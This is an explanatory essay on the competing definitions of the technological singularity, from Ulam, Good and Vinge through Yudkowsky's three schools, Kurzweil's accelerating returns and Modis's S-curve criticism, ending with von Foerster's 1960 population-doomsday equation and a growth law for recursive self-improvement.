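# The technological singularity: its definitions, and whether AI that writes its own software would break the trend of technological progress

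## Where the idea came from and what a reader needs to know first

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change in which machines more capable than people drive technological progress so fast, or in such strange directions, that earlier expectations about the future stop applying. Writers have used the term for several claims, some of which contradict each other. Much of the current debate is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does part or all of the work of building a better one. AI systems can do this work because they are computer programs that can write programs. Writers disagree about whether recursive self-improvement would only speed up technological progress or break its past trend.

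### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on nuclear weapons and early computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life as people knew it could not go on. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, so the term would have come easily to either man. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without a date or quotation marks, so the famous wording may be Ulam's own.

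Neither that sentence nor von Neumann's published views on technology from about the same period mention intelligent machines. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine, he observed that faster technology had mostly not shortened the time things took, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. People had instead used the extra speed to act over larger areas. He worried that this expansion was running out of room, since by the 1950s those areas were approaching the size of the Earth. Nuclear weapons had also made even large countries militarily unstable. He expected the crisis to deepen up to 1980 and wrote that nobody could say how it would end.

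Other people were already thinking about machines that would overtake their makers. In a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser also lists a 1959 report by the British statistician Irving John Good, who published the version of the idea that people usually cite in 1965.

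*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

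Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every person at every intellectual task, so it would also be better than any person at designing machines. The definition doesn't show that each new machine will improve on its predecessor by as much as the one before did, or in less time, and the passage has no figures for either. Good did answer a practical objection from B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless because making human brains in the usual way is easier. Good offered the guess that anyone able to build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

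Most of the rest of the paper concerns how brains store and recall meaning. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His technical guesses were much more accurate. He thought the machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural net, learn through positive and negative reinforcement, and handle ordinary language with ease, all of which fits the leading AI systems of the 2020s. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. He left open whether the machine would be good for people, writing that it would be worth far more to the world than the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain".

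Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a writer of science fiction, made "the Singularity" the name of an event. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored, defined its cause as the creation of minds with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways to get there:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
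- Large computer networks, together with their users, could do the same.
- The link between a person and a computer could become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depend, but he knew this basis was uncertain. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that computers as powerful as the brain were ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been less powerful than the brain by a factor of ten billion.

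Vinge thought von Neumann "is still thinking of normal progress", and the *Fortune* essay supports that reading. He thought Good had described the runaway but not its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not remain a tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge saw superhuman minds as the defining feature of the singularity, partly because he thought people could not foresee what would happen once they existed. Without them, he thought, better technology would bring only a glut of riches.

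Vinge wrote that if the Singularity failed to arrive, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century because people could not automate the complex design work that further progress required. There would be a golden age and then an end to progress. His forecast therefore depended, like Good's argument, on machines taking over the work of design. He also allowed for a gradual change. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), his notes for a later lecture, describes both a hard takeoff and a soft one, which would last for years and might leave people arguing about when it began and ended.

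### How developers build an AI model

Good and Vinge treated "the machine" as a single object that a designer could improve. A modern AI system has several parts, and the cost and speed of improving them vary widely.

The core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Engineers write the code that lays out the network and trains it, but not the weights. During training, the network works through examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. A trained model consists of these weights and a comparatively small amount of code to run them.

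The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the stages of developing an AI model. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The next stage, post-training, uses less computing power and more human labour. Developers train the model further on selected material, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so this part of the training needs less human judgment. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

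A trained model takes in text or images and produces more text or images. To enable it to act, developers surround it with additional software called scaffolding, which supplies tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets the model work through a long task step by step. A model set up this way is called an agent. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

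The training run that produces a finished model is a small part of the effort. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind released models took about 10 percent of research spending on computing power at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The estimates are rough, and they are in dollars. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably lower than their share of the spending. Even so, the figures suggest that AI research is not mainly a matter of writing code, since researchers also need chips and time to find out whether their ideas work.

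Of these, the chips are clearly hardware, while the training code and the scaffolding are clearly software, which people or AI systems can write directly. The weights are software in the sense that they are a file one can copy, but getting better weights means running a training process. Experiments and training runs use software and hardware together. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought defines software improvements broadly, to include better network designs, training methods, data and scaffolding, provided that they get more out of existing chips.

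Forethought asks whether AI systems that can automate AI research would set off runaway progress through software alone. A software intelligence explosion is runaway progress of this kind with the stock of chips held fixed. Forethought concentrates on software because sceptics of an intelligence explosion often doubt that AI systems could build better chips fast enough to drive one, and better software would not have to wait for new chips. Companies are also buying far more chips, and progress that comes from those purchases is little evidence of what self-written software can do. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

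The way developers build models also affects the feedback loop's generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the improved one. An agent that rewrites its own scaffolding can use the new version at once, with the same weights. One that invents a better post-training method has to wait for another round of post-training. If it improves the network's basic design, the wait includes a new pre-training run, which currently takes weeks or months, on top of the experiments that showed the design was worth the money. Faster programming shortens only some of these steps.

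### Growth curves in numbers

The word "exponential" has a narrower meaning than "very fast", which is how people often use it. The question of whether AI progress would break with its past depends on that narrower meaning. Suppose some measure of AI ability starts at 1 and then grows by one of these rules.

| Year | Linear (add 1 each year) | Exponential (double each year) | Faster than exponential (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on) |
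|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so the percentage increase shrinks, falling to only 10 percent in the tenth year. Exponential growth keeps the percentage constant, here at 100 percent a year. The numbers become large but remain predictable, since anyone who knows the doubling time can work out the whole column. In the last column, the percentage itself rises, from 100 percent in the first year to 1,000 percent in the tenth. This is super-exponential growth, and it eventually overtakes every exponential. A quantity that grew tenfold every year would still be well ahead of the last column in year 10, but would fall behind it in year 21.

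Growth is even more extreme if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next six months, and the next three, then infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the number reaches infinity on a definite date. This is singular growth, the closest match to what "singularity" means in mathematics. The values in the last column of the table become enormous, but they are finite in every year.

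Recursive self-improvement could produce any of these patterns. If each generation of AI systems multiplies ability by the same factor and takes the same time to build the next, growth is exponential, even if humans do none of the work. If the factor stays the same but each generation takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. If each gain is smaller than the last because the easy improvements are gone, growth can slow towards linear. Vinge called the change he foresaw "an exponential runaway", but he also expected each new kind of mind to arrive on "a still-shorter time scale", which would make growth faster than exponential if the gains from one mind to the next were equal.

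The curves are also hard to tell apart at the start. All three columns have the same value in year 1. In year 2 the exponential is at 4 and the faster curve is at 6, a gap that a poor measure of ability could easily hide.

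## What people mean by the singularity

Good never used the word "singularity", and Vinge gave it more than one meaning in a single essay. Later writers added others. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, identified nine meanings in the literature and named people who used them.

| Meaning | What happens | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
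| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People cannot predict the future from what they now know | Vernor Vinge |
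| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when AI succeeds humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the system | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Progress stops speeding up and starts slowing down | The Extropians, Theodore Modis |
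| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in a finite time | Few people, if any |

Sandberg, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, repeated the list in *Models of a Singularity* (2011). He thought the major groups were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on the dangers of AI, had already divided the discussion into the same three groups, which he called schools. For each school he stated a core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

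Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, collected sixteen quotations and invited readers to supply the seventeenth. Almost all of them fit one of Sandberg's meanings. The hardest to place is by Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who imagined people handing more and more decisions to machines until they depended on them too much to switch them off. That would be a new form of organisation, so it belongs with the phase transitions if anywhere, but it could happen slowly and visibly.

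### The event horizon reading

On the event horizon reading, people cannot foresee what happens after smarter-than-human minds exist. This is Sandberg's prediction horizon with one specific cause. In Yudkowsky's account, the school's core claim is that such minds would make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because nobody could know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart. His example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level.

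Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of this school, but Vinge's position softened. In a 1983 *Omni* passage that Danaylov reprints, Vinge compared the creation of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding", which is close to the strong claim. In his 2005 lecture notes, he wrote only that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", and that nothing need become infinite. Even in his 1993 essay, he guessed at the world afterwards. He thought that humans might die out, and that machines of human ability might survive as components of larger minds, some of them doing only signal processing.

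A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that the phrase "event horizon" does not come from that essay. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and no light escapes from inside it. The commenters also noted that physicists can predict what happens to an object as it crosses one. Their theories fail only at or near the singularity.

The Extropians, a movement of technological optimists that formed around the magazine *Extropy* from 1988, raised a better objection. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues expected Vinge's horizon to recede, because people in 2030 will see further past 2030 than people in 1990 could. This objection works against a horizon caused by the speed of change alone, but less well against Vinge's, which he tied to a specific event, the arrival of minds that people cannot match.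 His horizon would recede only if people became smarter too.

### The intelligence explosion and the arrival of superintelligence

The core claim of this school comes from Good's argument. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky applied this loop to more than AI. For example, people with computers connected to their brains might use their extra intelligence to design better connections.

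Yudkowsky's strong claim uses an analogy from nuclear physics: each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom in a bomb causes more than one other to split. If each improvement led to 0.9 others on average, one improvement would produce ten in all, counting itself, before the process died out. At 0.99 it would produce a hundred. Above 1 the expected total has no limit, and Yudkowsky expected the ascent to stop only at physical limits, far above human intelligence. He also expected it to run at the speed of transistors rather than of human neurons. But an average above 1 does not guarantee that speed, because each round could still take years.

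The summary on LessWrong also places the philosopher David Chalmers in this school. In his analysis of the singularity, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he set out the argument as premises leading from human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

A simpler definition requires only that smarter-than-human minds come into existence. The Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on AI risk, used it, and so did Yudkowsky (2002) in a mailing-list message, before he drew up his three schools. Such minds could arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with a model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year, so machines eventually overtake people. This might still come as a surprise, because people notice differences in ability more easily near their own level than far below it.

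Researchers who work on AI safety now mostly avoid the word "singularity", according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on the subject. They instead use the terms "hard takeoff" for a sudden transition to superintelligence and "soft takeoff" for a gradual one. A hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, because human engineers might make a large enough leap through ordinary work. Recursive self-improvement might also begin gradually. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff.

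### The accelerating change reading and Kurzweil's law

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularize the singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defined it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life changes irreversibly. This definition doesn't mention superhuman minds or unpredictability, though Kurzweil expected superhuman minds. As Yudkowsky describes the school, its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive.

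*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains the curves with a theory of the same name, which it applies to biological evolution as well as technology. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, so the exponential rate itself rises. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil expected a new method to replace it each time and keep the overall trend going.

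Sandberg sets out the equations, with *W* as the world's knowledge and *V* as the speed of technology. If *V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*, knowledge grows exponentially at the constant rate *c*₁*c*₂. Kurzweil then multiplies the second equation by the resources available for computing, *N*, which grow exponentially on their own. The growth rate becomes *c*₁*c*₂*N*, so it rises exponentially too. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. Sandberg objected that *N* ought to depend on *W*, because more knowledge should also enlarge the economy that pays for computers. With any such feedback, which Kurzweil leaves out, the same equations give singular growth, in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date.

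Kurzweil drew his evidence from two kinds of data. The first is the price of computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend had continued through five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The second kind is a set of milestones in the history of life and technology, such as the first cells, agriculture and the personal computer. Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago it happened, with both scales logarithmic, and got a roughly straight line. To show that the line did not depend on his choice of events, he combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

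Kurzweil concluded from this that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling every ten years gives about 14,800, which is close enough because he also expected the doublings to speed up. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He put the singularity in 2045.

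Kurzweil wrote that growth at the singularity would look almost vertical to people without enhanced minds, but that from a mathematical perspective there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture". He saw the singularity as a continuation of the existing trend, so anyone who expects AI that writes its own software to break that trend disagrees with him. He also thought people could say meaningful things about life after the singularity, although he found this difficult.

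### Criticism of Kurzweil's curves

The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that growth in nature is never exponential for long but follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The S-curve falls visibly behind the matching exponential once it reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling. If the trends were reaching that point in 2005, when Kurzweil thought they were about to become explosive, they had less than a tenfold increase left. Modis got a similar limit, at most a factor of 14, from the history of American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip.

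This argument depends on knowing where a technology is on its S-curve, which early data cannot establish. Modis himself put the ceiling for Internet use in the United States at 72 percent of the population and believed the country had already reached it, but use has since risen well past that figure.

Modis's criticism of the milestones is stronger, because Kurzweil took them from data that Modis himself had collected and published in 2002 and 2003. Modis says that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One list came without dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

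Modis combined the events into 28 main milestones and fitted two curves to them, which matched the past about equally well. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within a year after that. The S-curve predicted the next one around 2033. Modis's later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that none of the three milestones due by 2018 appeared. That counts against the exponential, but it depends on Modis's own judgment of what qualifies as a milestone on the scale of agriculture or the steam engine. He suggests that advances in AI might form part of the milestone due around 2033.

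The milestones may not have accelerated. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and Modis recalls a woman telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet. If historians list about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the nine thousand before those, the gaps between listed events shrink towards the present. Kurzweil's chart would then show a straight line whatever the true pace of change was. His use of fifteen lists does not remove this bias, because the people who compiled them were all looking back from about the same time.

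According to Modis, Kurzweil had two replies to the S-curve argument. He conceded that exponential trends eventually level off, but thought this would happen too long after the singularity to matter. He also argued that as one technology's S-curve flattens, another begins. Modis answered that a series of small S-curves can itself add up to a large one. The history of computing supports Kurzweil on this point, at least up to 2001, since five technologies in a row kept the trend going.

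The data have not supported Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate keeps rising. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, but that even Kurzweil's own data fell short by a factor of about a hundred. At one doubling a year, that is a delay of six or seven years. This is compatible with exponential growth, but it counts against double exponential growth and the 2045 date.

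Kurzweil's general record as a forecaster is harder to assess. He rated 89 of the 108 predictions in his 1999 book "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and one "just wrong", but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found them difficult and contentious to score.

### Definitions based on the shape of a curve

In a model of singular growth, the vertical asymptote is the date at which growth reaches infinity. Sandberg doubted that anybody expects this to happen to real technology. The nearest exception he found was the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Sandberg thought the word "singularity" had done harm by leading critics to assume that the whole idea involved infinities and to dismiss it as unphysical. A model with an asymptote can still describe growth accurately for a while, and the asymptote marks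 roughly when something outside the model must start to determine growth.

The Extropians defined the singularity as the moment when technological progress is fastest. Hibbert and colleagues argued that we should expect such a moment. A new technology such as agriculture supports a larger population, which includes more people who can invent things, so the next technology comes sooner. Physical limits such as the speed of light must eventually slow this process down, so the rate of progress has to peak at some point. This peak is singular in the ordinary sense that it happens once.

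Yudkowsky dismissed this as a mere definition, without the separate premises and conclusion that a thesis needs. That is a little unfair, since the FAQ does contain an argument, but he was right that little follows from reaching the peak. People could identify the peak only afterwards, and it may already have passed. Modis's S-curve puts the fastest change in the mid-1990s, and a study that Sandberg cites puts the peak for physics in 1925.

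There are also models of Sandberg's phase transitions and complexity disasters. Robin Hanson, an economist, described the world economy as a series of growth modes, with output doubling every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Under this model there have already been several singularities, and another would follow if the pattern continued. In West's model of cities, growth leads to collapse unless an innovation resets the process, and the innovations have to come at ever shorter intervals.

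### Four test cases

The definitions are easiest to tell apart when they disagree about the same event. Consider four possible futures:

- **Superhuman AI without faster progress.** AI systems surpass people at every intellectual task, but technology advances at its old rate because slow experiments and factories hold it back.
- **Fast progress without superhuman AI.** Human researchers with better tools advance technology ten times as fast as before.
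- **Fast but foreseeable progress.** Superhuman AI systems design better successors and technology speeds up enormously, along a curve that forecasters had drawn in advance and with roughly the results they expected.
- **A jump followed by a plateau.** AI systems design better successors, pass human ability and make ten years of progress in one year. Then improvement stops.

| Definition | Superhuman AI without faster progress | Fast progress without superhuman AI | Fast but foreseeable progress | A jump followed by a plateau |
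|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event horizon | Yes, if people cannot foresee what the AI does | No | No | Yes, if people cannot foresee what the AI does |
| Intelligence explosion | No | No | Yes | Yes, but a short one |
| Accelerating change | No | Only if it continues an old curve | Yes, if the curve extends past trends | No |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vertical asymptote | No | Only if the curve has one | Only if the curve has one | No |
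| Fastest progress | No | Yes, at the peak | Yes, at the peak | Yes, during the jump |

Sandberg's self-improving technology is a weaker form of accelerating change. The table leaves out phase transitions and complexity disasters because the four descriptions are not enough to tell whether society has reorganised itself or broken down.

No future in the table is a singularity under every definition. Fast but foreseeable progress comes closest. It would still refute the strong event horizon claim, since it combines superhuman minds with successful forecasts. Vinge dismissed fast progress without superhuman AI as a glut of riches. A plateau is compatible with Yudkowsky's strong claim only if it lies far above human ability, because he expected improvement to continue until it met physical limits.

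### Whether the three schools contradict each other

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. The core claims do support each other loosely. If technology accelerates, smarter minds probably arrive sooner, and if those minds improve technology, it accelerates further. But the claims do not imply one another. For example, superhuman AI could make the future stranger without making progress faster. Sandberg warned that writers often treat developments that would probably happen together as though they had to happen together.

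Yudkowsky's main example for the second half is a forecast for 2099 made by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The forecaster assumes that people can predict events after superhuman AI, which contradicts the strong event horizon claim, and that progress will continue at its old pace, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

Both contradictions are real as he worded the claims, but the one with the event horizon reading is narrower than it looks. A person could predict how much computing power the world will have in 2099 without knowing what superhuman minds will do with it. The contradiction also doesn't extend to events before those minds exist, and Vinge himself used the hardware trend to estimate when they would arrive.

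Whether accelerating change conflicts with the intelligence explosion depends on which curve the forecaster extends. Kurzweil expected progress to outpace the historical rate of Moore's law. He wrote that machines would improve their own designs in ever faster cycles, and that this is "exactly what is predicted by" his formula for accelerating progress. He and Yudkowsky therefore expect much the same feedback loop, but they disagree about whether past data can be used to predict its speed. If AI systems that write their own software push progress well above Kurzweil's curve, which already bends upwards, the strong accelerating change claim is false. If progress stays on the curve, there may still be an intelligence explosion in the core sense, but it won't break the trend.

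The strong event horizon claim conflicts with the intelligence explosion, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The claim rules out predicting what superhuman minds will do, and saying that they will keep improving themselves up to physical limits is such a prediction. Vinge accepted both ideas without contradiction because he held the milder version of the event horizon claim, and Danaylov places him in both schools for this reason. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft* made a similar point about Kurzweil, who gives AI a major role and discusses the limits of prediction in terms close to Vinge's. Since one person can fit more than one school, Yudkowsky's schools are more useful for classifying claims than people.

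### The singularity as a religious story

Some critics see the singularity as a religious idea in technical language. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books on robotics and AI follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a flawed world gives way to a perfect one and people receive new bodies. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* is blunter and refers to a "cult" and the "rapture of the geeks". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticises Kurzweil for using an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

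Many of Kurzweil's claims fit this reading. He expected people to live as long as they want, and in the last of his six epochs of history, intelligence spreads through the cosmos and "the universe wakes up". Some religious believers welcome the comparison. *Accelerating Change*, a page on a religious website, connects accelerating technology with a flood of knowledge foretold in the Mormon scriptures. Vinge joked about the comparison, listing "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism" among the reasons for the name.

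An idea's resemblance to religion does not settle whether it is true. Warnings about nuclear war also resemble stories about the end of the world, but nuclear weapons are real. Yudkowsky complained that people who call the singularity a geek religion have often heard none of the three claims, and he listed their version as a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism". The resemblance can still matter if hope of escaping death draws people to a forecast, because the number of believers is then weak evidence and their choice of data needs checking. That is a fair worry about Kurzweil's milestones, but it has less force against Good's argument, which offers no hope of salvation.

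### Claims that it has already begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025) with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the next sentence, he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. These two statements conflict on Vinge's reading, because the horizon comes with superhuman minds, which Altman placed in the future. Altman also found the world "much less weird than it seems like it should be", which does not match the unknowable future Vinge described. He seems to have used "event horizon" to mean a point of no return. On that reading, he was claiming that the transition to superintelligence is under way and will not stop, and the word "gentle" suggests a soft takeoff. *Thanks For the Memos*, a long reply to the essay, mainly criticizes its reassuring tone.

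Fortune (2025) weighed Altman's claim against an experiment in which an AI system modified its own code, and concluded that he might be right. Such an experiment is evidence of recursive self-improvement, but not of the very fast progress that an intelligence explosion requires. The researchers could also follow every change the system made, so they had not crossed a horizon in Vinge's sense.

*The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026) collects similar statements by other executives. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", which is also a claim about recursive self-improvement, though a modest one. Elon Musk went further and said that the world had entered the singularity, but nobody can check that without a definition. Under the accelerating change definition, such an announcement was possible much earlier, since Kurzweil wrote in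 2005 that the world was already "in the early stages of this transition".

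## Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published a forecast that the number of people on Earth would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois had gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted one formula to all of them:

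*N* = 179 billion ÷ *τ*⁰·⁹⁹

Here *N* is the number of people and *τ* is the number of years left until a critical date. The fit put that date at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, and its typical error was about 7 percent. The curve is very nearly a hyperbola, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves.

The three authors chose this shape because people can communicate and cooperate. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space, but a larger human population might cope better with its environment and grow by a higher percentage each year. If that percentage is roughly proportional to the number of people, the formula follows. The authors estimated that Napoleon could have used it to predict the critical date to within 30 years. They also ran it backwards, which gave a population of one person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe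 existed.

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with population estimates for 1960 from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*, for 2000 from the statistics site GeoRank, and for 2025 from Statistics Times' *World population*.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 2000 | 7.01 billion | 6.16 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.23 billion |

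One day before the critical date, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, with roughly two square metres of land each. The authors wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

The forecast did well for three decades. Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, and the historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the first shortfall to around 1993. The population had stayed close to the hyperbola for thirty years after its growth rate stopped rising. According to Our World in Data, that rate peaked at 2.2 percent a year in 1962 and 1963. The population ran ahead of schedule because the formula's rate was then only about 1.5 percent. But the formula's rate rises as the date approaches, and it passed 2.2 percent in about 1982 and reached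 29 percent in 2023, when the real figure was 0.9 percent.

The date passed without incident because people had fewer children. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that von Foerster did not account for this choice. The 1960 paper did discuss it as a remedy, but von Foerster and his coauthors calculated that stabilizing the population would require cutting the birth rate by about half, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. MacEachern reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

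The exact day was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the passing of the day does not refute it, but the population figures do. Even with the critical date moved to the late end of that margin, the formula gives about 27 billion people for 2025. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster never expected the disaster. According to Rocha, the larger point was that a complex system adapts and regulates itself, so its past is a poor guide to its future.

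### The growth law

Von Foerster's model of population is a special case of a more general law. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a common way to model recursive self-improvement:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ

*A* is the capability or efficiency of AI systems, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it increases, and *k* is a constant. The growth exponent *p* determines how much a better system helps with further improvement. Doubling *A* multiplies the speed of improvement by 2ᵖ. If *p* is 0, better systems give no help, and if *p* is 1, a system twice as good improves twice as fast. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes von Foerster's model in this form with an exponent of about 2.

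The table shows how *A* grows for five values of *p*. In every row *A* starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year.

| *p* | Type of growth | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0 | Linear | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 |
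| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 | Infinite |

To see where the infinity comes from, rewrite the law with everything that depends on *A* on one side, as *A*⁻ᵖ d*A* = *k* d*t*, and integrate. With *A*₀ as the starting value, the result for any *p* other than 1 is:

*A*¹⁻ᵖ = *A*₀¹⁻ᵖ − (*p* − 1)*kt*

When *p* is above 1, the exponent 1 − *p* is negative, so the left side gets smaller as *A* gets larger. The right side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite time. At that moment *A* is infinite. The time is:

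*t*\* = *A*₀¹⁻ᵖ ÷ ((*p* − 1)*k*)

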